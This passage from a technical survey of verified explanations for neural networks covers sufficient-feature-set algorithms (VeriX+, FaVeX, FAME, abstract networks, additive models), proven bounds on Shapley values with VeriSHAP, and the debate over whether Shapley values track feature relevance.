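| MNIST, convolutional | 5% | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1% | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
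| GTSRB, convolutional | 1% | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 589 | 438 s | 466 | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |
| Aircraft taxiing, transformer | 1% | 150 | 749 s | 91 | 378 s |
| IMDB film reviews, transformer | 0.05 | 20 | 161 s | 15 | 37 s |

The new order made the traffic-sign explanations over a third smaller but hardly affected the MNIST ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to using ε in the ranking, since VeriX's queries set a pixel to zero or reverse it even when the region allows a change of only 1 per cent. However, queries that change each pixel by ε might achieve some of the improvement without using the weights, and the comparison does not show how much.

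VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that tests both halves of a list before splitting either. This can make up for a poor order. With VeriX's order on the convolutional traffic-sign network, QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 569 to 506 pixels. With the bound-based order, it reduced the average by less than one pixel and increased the time from 251 to 330 seconds.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses six tiny image networks, each with only 20 ReLUs. The convolutional ones have no ReLUs in their convolutional layers. The time of four minutes per traffic sign therefore doesn't show how long a realistic network would take, and Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, VeriX+, does not yet scale to large models.

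The film-review results cover only reviews longer than 500 tokens whose explanations have fewer than 50 tokens, so the average explanation length of 15 tokens is lower than it would be for all long reviews. The free words may move within a distance of 0.05 of the numbers that represent them. Almost all points in this region correspond to no actual word, and the region may contain no other word. The nearest-neighbour region that La Malfa and colleagues used is easier to interpret in that respect.

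### Aircraft taxiing

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. The network takes images from a camera on the right wing, cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels, and has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. Because it returns a distance instead of a class, a set of pixels is sufficient if the estimate can move by no more than a chosen amount δ when the other pixels change by up to 5 per cent.

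The explanations mostly followed the centreline and the more distant line. Some also included the dark area at the bottom of the image, where the centreline would appear if the aircraft were in a different position. This is reassuring, because a network that relied on the grass or a building might fail at another airport. But a few images can only suggest that the network uses the right features.

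The proofs do not support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that modest changes, such as a difference in brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. The proofs hold only if the explanation's pixels stay exactly the same, but a change in the weather would affect the whole image. If the verifier settled every check, each pixel in the explanation has a counterexample to that conclusion, an image in which no pixel changes by more than 5 per cent but the estimate moves by more than δ. A uniform change in brightness might still be harmless, but that would need a separate proof.

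### Explanation size as a warning sign

The size of an explanation may indicate whether a prediction is reliable. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. The figure was 466 for digits that an attacker had altered, even when the network classified them correctly. A likely reason is that fewer pixels can be left free to vary when a decision is close to changing, so explanation size partly measures robustness.

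To test size as an error detector, they collected 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions on each of two data sets, MNIST and GTSRB. Size alone performed about as well as the network's confidence in its prediction. A classifier that used both size and confidence identified wrong predictions with 82 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 73 per cent on GTSRB. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent on either data set.

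These figures would be worse in practice, where wrong predictions are much rarer than in the test. The MNIST network is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the detector made mistakes equally often on correct and wrong predictions, only about 23 per cent of its warnings would be for wrong predictions.

The results were better for images unlike anything in the training data. Wu and colleagues gave the convolutional MNIST network 300 digits, 300 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and with the same dimensions. The probability that a randomly chosen image had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit was 93 per cent for photographs and 98 per cent for traffic signs. Explanation size separated the groups better than the network's confidence did.

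However, photographs and handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, and Wu and colleagues did not compare explanation size with the best existing detectors. Explanations for this network also took 42 seconds on average, while confidence requires a single query. Explanation size would therefore be most useful when someone already needs the explanation for another purpose.

### Choosing ε

A set that is sufficient for a large ε is also sufficient for any smaller one, because the smaller region lies inside the larger. The reverse does not hold. In the three-input network, let each free feature move by at most ε from its value in (1, 1, 0) without leaving the cube. The deletion algorithm then returns:

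| ε | Order x1, x2, x3 | Order x2, x1, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.625 | no features | no features |
| 0.625 to just below 0.875 | {x3} | {x3} |
| 0.875 to 1 | {x2, x3} | {x1} |

When ε is below 0.625, no permitted change affects the decision, so no feature needs to be fixed. At ε = 0.8, fixing x3 is sufficient, and the lowest possible score is 0.15. Fixing x3 is no longer sufficient at ε = 0.9, because the network rejects (0.1, 0.1, 0), where x1 and x2 have each moved by 0.9. In the second order, the explanation changes from {x3} to {x1} as ε grows.

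Researchers use the term "distance-restricted explanations" for sufficient sets with a limited ε. Each check in the deletion algorithm is then an ordinary robustness check with some features held fixed, so any verifier that proves robustness can perform it. Huang and Marques-Silva used this connection in 2023, in experiments with only five features. Izza and colleagues extended the approach to larger inputs in 2024 with a different kind of binary search. When Wu and colleagues compared methods on the fully connected traffic-sign network, that search needed 3,826 verifier calls per image on average, while VeriX+ with QuickXplain needed 511.

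The distance limit ε addresses the same problem as the background rules of Yu and colleagues, which exclude combinations of features that never occur. It requires no knowledge of the data, but it excludes realistic inputs that lie further away. In a loan application, for example, income and employment often change together, and both changes could exceed ε.

No single value of ε suits every network. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could be free at ε = 1 per cent, but more pixels had to be held as ε grew. They also trained a second MNIST network on altered digits to make it more robust. With this network, the share of correctly classified digits that needed no held pixels at ε = 5 per cent rose from 4 to 52 per cent, so the explanation at that ε is empty for more than half of them.

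Wu and colleagues suggest computing explanations for several values of ε and colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it can be free. A user can then see how the explanation changes with ε before choosing a value for the application.

The choice should also reflect how the input can change in practice. Pixels usually have 256 brightness levels, so the ε of 0.5 per cent in the first traffic-sign experiments allows each free pixel to change by about one level. A proof for such a small region does not cover a shadow or sticker on the sign, even one that leaves every pixel of the explanation unchanged.

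## Explanations when the proof search runs out of time

When a verifier runs out of time and answers "unknown", the deletion algorithm keeps the feature in the explanation, so the explanation stays sufficient but may no longer be subset-minimal. It is also harder to interpret, because it includes both features that can change the decision and features kept only because the verifier timed out.

The three-input network can illustrate this. Suppose the verifier computes linear bounds, queries the input where the bound is lowest, and gives up if that settles nothing. For the accepted input (1, 1, 0), with the whole cube as the region, the algorithm might proceed as follows:

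1. Try x2. The score is at least 0.75, so x2 becomes free.
2. Try x3. The lower bound is exactly 0, and the network accepts the input where the bound is lowest, (1, 0, 1). The answer is "unknown", so x3 stays held.
3. Try x1. The network rejects (0, 0, 0), so x1 stays held.

The result is {x1, x3}, although {x1} alone is sufficient, as a single split on the second neuron would have shown.

De Palma and colleagues propose an algorithm, FaVeX, that reports these cases separately. It sorts the features into three groups:

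- *proved*: the verifier has shown that these features can all vary together without changing the decision
- *counterexample*: letting the feature vary as well led to a different decision
- *unresolved*: the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample in time

Unlike the deletion algorithm, FaVeX lets unresolved features keep varying in later checks, so the search for counterexamples covers more inputs. In the example, x3 is unresolved after step 2 but remains free, so all three features vary in step 3, and the network rejects (0, 0, 1). FaVeX therefore reports x2 as proved, x3 as unresolved and x1 as the counterexample feature.

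Holding the counterexample and unresolved features fixed together is guaranteed to be sufficient, but holding only the counterexample features fixed may not be. With a complete verifier, no feature is unresolved, so the result is an ordinary subset-minimal set.

Counterexamples found in this way are weaker evidence that a feature matters, because unresolved features may have changed too. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine features from breast cancer data. The verifier proves that x1 to x5 can vary, finds a counterexample for x6 and times out on x7. It can prove that x8 can vary too if x7 is held fixed, but FaVeX leaves x7 free. The verifier then finds a counterexample for x8, so FaVeX includes x8 in the explanation, which would still be sufficient without it. The paper's formal definition rules out such features, but the algorithm never tests x8 with only the proved features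 free.

One extra query per counterexample, with the unresolved features reset to their original values, could identify the stronger counterexamples. If the decision still differs from the original, the feature being tested can't be dropped from the explanation.

### Reusing work from the previous check

Consecutive checks are nearly identical because each adds only one or a few features to those already free. FaVeX takes advantage of this in two ways.

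FaVeX stores the cases into which branch and bound has divided the problem, such as "second neuron active" and "second neuron inactive", and starts the next check from them instead of from the undivided problem. This is safe because the cases together cover every input, whichever features are free. The verifier still has to compute new bounds for each case, so a long list can slow it down. FaVeX therefore discards lists above a set length.

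FaVeX also starts each counterexample search from the previous one. It takes the input that came closest to changing the decision, fixes the already free features at their values in that input, and varies only the newly freed feature. In the three-input network, the lowest score with x1 held is 0.25, for example at (1, 0, 1). Keeping x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 while moving x1 to 0 lowers the score to −0.75, so one query finds a counterexample. If this narrow search fails, the verifier continues with its usual search.

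Like VeriX+, FaVeX tries to free features in batches, but once it finds a single feature that it can't free, it switches to trying one at a time. It also ranks features by a lower bound on the margin, whereas VeriX+ uses a bound on the chosen class's score, which doesn't reflect changes in the other classes' scores.

These changes make explanations much faster to compute for small networks. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, binary search took an average of 477 seconds per explanation over 100 images. Reusing cases cut this to 275 seconds, adding the narrow counterexample search cut it to 55, and adding the switch to single features cut it to 30. The explanations stayed at about 287 pixels throughout.

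### Results on larger networks

De Palma and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks, with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLUs, and limited each check to 60 seconds. Both networks had certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. The table compares the standard definition, under which unresolved pixels stay fixed during later checks, with the new one. FaVeX computed the explanations under both definitions, so the differences come from the definition.

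| ReLUs and data | Images | Pixels in explanation, standard | Time, standard | Pixels in explanation, new | Of these, with a counterexample | Time, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, MNIST | 10 | 248 | 2,690 s | 255 | 160 | 613 s |
| 25,000, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 461 | 8,984 s | 462 | 210 | 1,151 s |
| 230,000, MNIST | 3 | 452 | 14,318 s | 457 | 207 | 4,447 s |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 731 | 25,487 s | 733 | 467 | 6,533 s |

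Under the standard definition, the search found no counterexamples, even after seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, so the explanations contained no evidence that any particular pixel mattered. Under the new definition, the search found hundreds of counterexamples, and the explanations were less than 3 per cent larger. The search also took less time, because a check ends as soon as it finds a counterexample.

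The algorithm itself made less difference on these networks. With the new definition and 230,000 ReLUs, testing pixels one at a time took 7,980 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 4,447 for FaVeX. On CIFAR-10 the times were 6,869 and 6,533 seconds, a difference of only 5 per cent on three images. Reusing cases had almost no effect. De Palma and colleagues suggest that, with so many neurons to split on, a split that helps one check is unlikely to help the next.

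### Whether such large explanations explain anything

For a network with 230,000 ReLUs, the average MNIST explanation contains 457 of 784 pixels. A person learns little from knowing that 58 per cent of an image is enough to fix the decision, especially when more than half of those pixels are unresolved. De Palma and colleagues agree that such a standard explanation is too coarse to be useful, but they argue that the counterexample pixels are the informative part. For one handwritten digit, these pixels cover a small part of the image and suggest a recognisable change to the digit.

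This argument is less convincing for the average image, where the counterexample pixels make up 26 per cent of a digit and 46 per cent of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The order of the checks also affects which pixels are in this group. For the same three photographs, four different orders gave averages of 467 to 729 counterexample pixels. The study did not test whether people understand the network better after seeing these pixels.

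The explanations are probably large partly because of the choice of ε. Certified training had made the networks resistant to changes of up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but the explanations for the largest network allow changes of up to 0.25 and 16/255. Many pixels may really be able to change the decision when changes that large are allowed, in which case a better verifier would not make the explanations much smaller.

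Computing time limits these methods to fairly small networks and images. To explain one digit, FaVeX took 21 seconds on a network with 20 ReLUs, 48 seconds with 100, 10 minutes with about 25,000 and 74 minutes with 230,000, although ε and the definition varied across the four tests. Larger images also take longer. At the largest network's rate of about six seconds per pixel, a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take around three and a half days, even if the network were no harder to verify.

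### Proving the explanation on a smaller network

The verifier can run each check faster on a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues build one by merging neurons that behave similarly over the perturbation region, such as neurons that all output nearly 1. They replace each group with a single neuron and an interval that covers the resulting error. The smaller network, which they call an abstract network, therefore returns an interval for each class score instead of a number.

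A set of features that is sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original. The construction guarantees that the abstract intervals contain the original scores for every input in the region. If holding a set of features fixed always keeps the chosen class's interval above those of the other classes, then its original score is also always the highest, so the decision can't change.

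The reverse does not hold, because merging alone can make intervals overlap. A simplified example in the paper has three hidden neurons and two classes. Holding the third feature fixed is enough to make the network choose class 2. With all three neurons merged, the score ranges are 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These overlap, so the proof fails. With only two neurons merged, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds.

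If a proof fails on the abstract network, the algorithm queries the original network with the counterexample. If the original network's decision also changes, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries the proof again on the larger network, continuing up to the original network if necessary. With a complete verifier and no time limit, it returns the same explanation as the deletion algorithm.

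Across 100 images from each data set, this reduced the average time by 41 per cent on MNIST (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36 per cent on CIFAR-10 (from 31 to 20 minutes) and 56 per cent on traffic signs (from 6.5 to 2.8 hours). The smaller networks were enough to settle most of the features.

The method is particularly useful when time is short, because it frees more features before the limit. The table shows the average number of pixels in each method's explanations under the same time limit.

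| Data | Time limit | Original network only | Abstract networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Adjusting the size of the abstract network as needed worked better than fixing it in advance, at least for digits. Within the time limit, a fixed network with half the neurons gave explanations of 286 pixels, and one with a tenth of them gave explanations of 507. On CIFAR-10, a fixed network with 90 per cent of the neurons did about as well as adjusting the size, with explanations of 311 pixels.

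### Freeing many features with one set of bounds

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids exact search for most features and doesn't require choosing a feature order. It computes linear bounds once and uses them to free many features together.

Testing features separately and freeing all those that pass would be unsound. In the three-input network, x1 and x2 can each vary over their whole range alone, but the network rejects (0, 0, 0), where both have changed. A linear bound avoids this mistake because it adds up the effects of all the varying features.

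For example, let each feature move by at most 0.8 from its value in (1, 1, 0). Linear bound propagation then gives

f ≥ x1 + 0.1875x2 − 0.8125x3 − 0.0875.

At (1, 1, 0), this lower bound is 1.1. Freeing x1 can reduce it by 0.8, freeing x2 by 0.15 and freeing x3 by 0.65. Any group of features whose reductions total less than 1.1 can therefore vary together. The reductions for x2 and x3 total 0.8, so freeing both leaves {x1} as the explanation. The reductions for x1 and x2 total 0.95, so freeing both leaves {x3}. The reductions for x1 and x3 total 1.45, which exceeds the bound.

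With more than two classes, each rival class has its own bound and budget. Finding the largest group of features that stays within every budget is a knapsack problem, a well-known type of optimisation problem. FAME repeats this step with tighter regions and then tests the remaining features one at a time.

FAME proves that each feature it frees can be freed, but the explanation is minimal only with respect to the bounds, so some features may stay fixed because the bounds are too loose. If the lower bound is negative at the explained input, the method can't free anything. To measure how far an explanation is from a truly minimal one, Boumazouza and colleagues search for counterexamples that show which features are necessary, and can then run VeriX+ to remove any others.

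They report smaller explanations and shorter run times than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. They also produced what they describe as the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods are impractical at that size, so it is also hard to tell how many of the pixels held fixed are unnecessary.

### Networks designed to be easier to explain

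Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a type of network whose structure makes the proofs easier. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant and each fᵢ is a small neural network with one feature as its input. Because features don't interact, the most that several free features can lower the score is the sum of what each can do alone.

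This makes it possible to find a smallest sufficient set by freeing features in order, starting with those that can lower the score least. Suppose the margin is 1 and four features can lower it by 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The last three can all be free, since together they lower it by 0.9, so the explanation needs only the first feature. If the deletion algorithm starts by freeing the first feature, it can free only one of the others and must hold two.

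The verifier only needs to narrow an interval for each of these reductions until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to put the features in order. Each of these checks involves a network with a single input, and they can all run in parallel. A binary search then finds how many features can be free, so the number of checks on the whole model grows logarithmically with the number of features.

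The table compares this method with the deletion algorithm on three data sets. The deletion algorithm used either a fixed order or an order based on sensitivity.

| Data | Smallest set | Time | Deletion, fixed order | Time | Deletion, by sensitivity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.6 | 635 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 12.4 | 474 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
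| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 | 318 s | 15.6 | 146 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

The method was much faster on two data sets but slower on HELOC. On the credit data, ordering the features by sensitivity gave explanations of nearly the same size, so most of the benefit there was shorter computing time.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds per explanation, but the verifier could confirm only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25 per cent on HELOC. The sampled explanations averaged 2.7 features on the credit data and 3.0 on HELOC, fewer than the average for the smallest sufficient sets. People usually interpret additive models from plots of sampled values, and these results suggest that such plots can miss low points that change a decision.

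The approach requires a developer to choose an additive model before training. Training an additive model to imitate an existing network would not remove this requirement, because a proof about the imitation might not hold for the original. Additive models also can't represent interactions, such as a level of debt that is risky only for people with a low income.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow each component to depend on several features. They prove that finding a smallest sufficient set can be as hard as in a general network, even when the number of features per component is limited to a small, fixed number. Under standard assumptions, the search then needs exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

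One way around this is to use a stricter definition of an explanation. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of features strongly sufficient if fixing them preserves the decision even when a free feature can take a different value in each component. The verifier can therefore analyse the components separately, and a mixed-integer program then finds the smallest strongly sufficient set. Every such set is also sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

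The three-input network has this form, with one component that depends on x1 and x2 and another on x2 and x3. When only x1 is held, the dependency problem of interval arithmetic appears again, because x2 can be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second. This gives a score of −0.75, so {x1} is not strongly sufficient. The smallest strongly sufficient sets have two features.

The other option is to limit how the components overlap. If the features fall into small groups that share no components, the verifier can treat each group as a unit, and the method returns a smallest sufficient set in the ordinary sense. This would not help with the three-input network, because x2 links all its features into one group.

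Refaeli and colleagues tested both options on nine tabular data sets with two features per component. With small separate groups, their method gave smaller explanations on average than the deletion algorithm on all nine data sets and was the fastest on seven. On HELOC, the average explanation contained 21 per cent of the features, compared with 55 and 62 per cent for two versions of the deletion algorithm. Strong sufficiency was the fastest on eight data sets but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

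Allowing more interactions can improve accuracy but makes the proofs harder. On bike-sharing data, raising the limit from two to four features per component increased accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent. The method solved every case with up to three features but had much more difficulty with four.

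## Proven bounds on Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much each feature adds to the score, which sufficient sets do not. KernelSHAP only estimates these values from samples, but range analysis can give proven lower and upper bounds on each exact value.

For a network with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ λ(|S|) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with λ(k) = k!(n − k − 1)!/n!.

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain i. The value function v(S) gives the score when only the features in S are present, so the difference in brackets is the change in score from adding i to S. The weight λ(|S|) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

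The value function also needs a rule for absent features. Boetius and colleagues take the features in S from the explained input and the others from each row of background data in turn, then average the score over all rows. If there is only one row, it is called the baseline.

Because features interact, feature i can contribute a different amount to each coalition, so the direct method evaluates all 2ⁿ coalitions. With 25 features and 100 background rows, it computes about 3.4 billion network outputs, and each additional feature doubles that number.

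### Bounding many coalitions together

VeriSHAP, the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, applies branch and bound to coalitions:

1. Put all coalitions without i into one group.
2. Use range analysis to find a lower and an upper bound on i's contribution within each group.
3. Multiply these bounds by the group's total weight and add up the results, which gives a lower and an upper bound on φᵢ.
4. If the gap is still too wide, take the groups that add most to it and split each on another feature j, into coalitions with j and coalitions without j. Return to step 2.

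A group of coalitions is defined by the features they all include and the features they all exclude, with the rest left undecided. Range analysis works on numbers, so VeriSHAP gives each feature a switch m, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The network receives m · x + (1 − m) · z, where x is the feature's value in the explained input and z is its value in the background row. Letting the undecided switches take any value between 0 and 1 turns the group into a box, over which interval or linear methods can bound the network's output. The box also contains points where features are only partly present, which match no coalition. On three small data sets, including these points loosened the bounds far less than the approximations inside the network did.

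The total weight of a group has a simple formula. If the group includes r features and has decided s features in all, its weight is

Λ = 1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. This is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before i and the s − r excluded ones come after it. The undecided features don't affect that probability, so VeriSHAP never has to list the coalitions in a group.

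The bounds in step 3 enclose the true Shapley value. Every coalition belongs to exactly one group, and its contribution lies between that group's bounds. Multiplying by positive weights and adding preserves both inequalities. If splitting continues until each group holds a single coalition, both bounds equal the exact value. This happens much earlier if the contribution is constant within each group. For a linear model, linear bounds give the exact value before any split.

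In the three-input network, let the baseline be (0, 0, 1), which has a score of −0.75, the lowest in the cube. To explain (1, 1, 0), write m3 for the switch of x3. Adding x2 raises the first neuron's output by 1, whether or not x1 is present, and changes the second neuron's output from ReLU(0.5 − m3) to 1.5 − m3. The contribution of x2 is therefore

1 − (1.5 − m3) + ReLU(0.5 − m3).

Linear bounds with the best slope place the contribution of x2 between 0 and 0.5. There is only one group, with weight 1, so the Shapley value of x2 has the same bounds. Splitting on x3 gives the exact contribution in each group, which is 0 without x3 and 0.5 with it. Each group has weight 1/2, so the Shapley value is 0.25.

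Feature x1 contributes 1 to every coalition. Feature x3 contributes 0.5 without x2 and 1 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The three Shapley values add up to 2, the difference between the score of 1.25 and the baseline score of −0.75.

VeriSHAP groups all 2ⁿ coalitions once, bounds the value function v in each group, and uses the same groups to bound every feature's Shapley value. Separate runs for each feature would repeat much of the work.

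### Exact values for different baselines

Exact computation removes the sampling error, but we still have to choose a baseline. The table gives the exact Shapley values of (1, 1, 0) for three baselines, the last of which was used earlier for KernelSHAP.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
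| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All nine values are correct. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), x3 gets no credit because it is 0 in both the baseline and the input being explained. Someone who used only the second row would conclude that x3 played no part in the acceptance, although raising it to 1 would lower the score by one point.

The baseline determines which comparison the values explain. The first row explains why this case scores higher than the worst possible case, and the third explains why it scores higher than a case in the middle of every range. Proofs about the network don't determine which baseline to use. A lender could justify either comparison, or one with the average applicant, but would have to state which it used.

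### How many features exact computation can handle

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that evaluates every coalition. They trained small networks on public data sets, explained ten test cases for each and used 100 background rows. The table gives median times. "Within 10%" means half the width of every interval is at most 10 per cent of the output being explained. A dash means the program ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit.

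| Data set | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
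| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Evaluating every coalition is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features. With more features, ExactSHAP ran out of memory, while VeriSHAP still found exact values for 25 features (2²⁵, or about 34 million, coalitions). On the sonar data, which has 60 features, VeriSHAP reached the 10 per cent level in 13 seconds.

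That level is fairly coarse for 60 features. Their Shapley values must add up to the difference between the output and the background average, so many of them are probably smaller than a tenth of the output, and the bounds may not determine their signs or order. In a longer run on one sonar case, the half-width fell to 1.13 per cent of the output after 400 seconds, which is enough to identify the larger contributions.

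VeriSHAP failed to reach useful bounds on three other data sets, which had 28, 56 and 58 features. The networks for two of these had only 16 and 8 hidden neurons, so neither the number of features nor the size of the network predicts the running time well. The width of the first interval predicts it better, so a user can recognise a hopeless case early. Across the tabular networks, the logarithm of this width had a correlation of 0.956 with the logarithm of the number of groups needed to reach the 10 per cent level.

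On the mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden neurons, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. They suspect that most of these networks had learned similar decision boundaries, so the result may not carry over to tasks where a larger network learns a more complicated function. The type of neuron also affects the running time. A mushroom network with eight ReLUs took 25 seconds, but one with smooth tanh neurons took 670 seconds, probably because its score is never exactly linear within a group.

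The best type of bound depends on whether the user wants exact values or a quick approximation. For a case from the car data, interval arithmetic gave exact values in 257 seconds, compared with 315 seconds for CROWN-IBP, which adds a backward pass of linear bounds. On the sonar case, however, interval arithmetic still had a half-width of 28.77 per cent after 400 seconds. α-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds for each group but processes fewer groups in the same time, ended at 1.37 per cent.

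The order of splitting involves a similar trade-off. Splitting the most uncertain groups first reached the 10 per cent level in 52 seconds on the car case. Splitting the least uncertain groups first took 190 seconds, but by then it had also produced the exact values.

Boetius and colleagues treated blocks of pixels in images as single features. They divided a handwritten 2 into an 8-by-8 grid and explained the score that a convolutional network gave to the class "4", with an all-zero image as the baseline. The 64 blocks form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, yet VeriSHAP produced bounds that showed the main pattern after 25 seconds and found the exact values after 34 seconds.

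This result depends heavily on the baseline. VeriSHAP finished so quickly because the value function was constant over many coalitions. If black pixels have the value 0, as is usual for these images, a completely black block is identical in the image and the baseline, so it can't contribute anything, and far fewer than 64 features matter. The same baseline rules out any credit for the empty background, although VeriX found that many of the pixels needed to fix a digit's class are there.

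### Using exact values to test the estimators

It is hard to tell how accurate an estimator is without exact Shapley values to compare it with. Researchers had exact values for networks with few features and for tree models with many, but results on either may not apply to larger networks. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values to test KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP and TreeMSR over 100 runs each. LeverageSHAP fits a regression similar to KernelSHAP's but chooses its coalitions according to how strongly each can influence the fit. TreeMSR fits a tree-based model to the sampled outputs and uses it to correct a sampling estimate.

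LeverageSHAP had a lower error than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests with fewer features. TreeMSR's performance varied widely between data sets, which the earlier tests on tree models had not shown. Someone who relied on those tests alone could therefore choose a poor estimator for a neural network.

A second experiment compared the estimators with VeriSHAP on the mushroom, credit default and car data. Boetius and colleagues increased the number of samples until the graphics processor ran out of memory. Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR reached VeriSHAP's accuracy, though a single run of either was much faster.

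A single run of an estimator doesn't indicate its own error, but repeated runs show how much the estimates vary. With KernelSHAP, 100 repetitions took 346, 123 and 351 seconds on the three data sets, compared with 25, 133 and 316 seconds for VeriSHAP's exact values. This comparison somewhat favors VeriSHAP, because ten repetitions would already give a rough idea of the spread. But repeated estimates show only how much they differ from each other, whereas VeriSHAP's interval is guaranteed to contain the exact value. For a network with 25 features, it is practical to compute the exact value when a decision is contested and use an estimator for routine cases.

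### Whether Shapley values track relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient set over all possible inputs, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the decision. It is also never needed to change the decision, because the smallest sets of changes that flip a decision contain only relevant features.

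*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The decision tree returns 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) it returns 0. Holding x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this result whatever x1 is, and no other subset-minimal set of features does so, so x1 is the only irrelevant feature. However, if every input is equally likely, x1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.1719, while the other three features have −0.1198 each.

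Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features to find out how common such cases are. Each function has 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,544 pairs of a function and an input. A function counts as affected if the problem occurs for at least one of its inputs.

| Problem | Functions affected | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
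| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has the value 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, not just four. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same problem in two previously published decision trees, for 19.7 per cent of inputs in one and about 17 per cent in the other. In classifiers built from five public data sets, it affected between 11.5 and 33.3 per cent of the inputs tested. These figures weight every combination of feature values equally, so they don't show how often the problem would arise for real cases.

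The three-input network also has relevant features with a Shapley value of 0. Its subset-minimal sufficient sets for (1, 1, 0) over the cube are {x1} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant. But x3 has a Shapley value of 0 with the baseline (0, 0, 0), and x2 has a value of 0 with the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

One reply is that readers should look at the sign of a Shapley value as well as its size. In the decision tree, the average output over all inputs is 0.1875. Fixing x1 to 0 raises the average to 0.375, because the tree can return 1 only when x1 is 0. The positive value for x1 is therefore correct, since x1 pushed the output towards 1 even though the tree returned 0. The three features with negative values pushed the output towards 0, and these are exactly the relevant features.

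Marques-Silva and Huang reject this reply because x1 plays no role in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. By their own counts, the sign helps in most cases but not all. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 cases, and the two have the same sign in only 11,776 of those.

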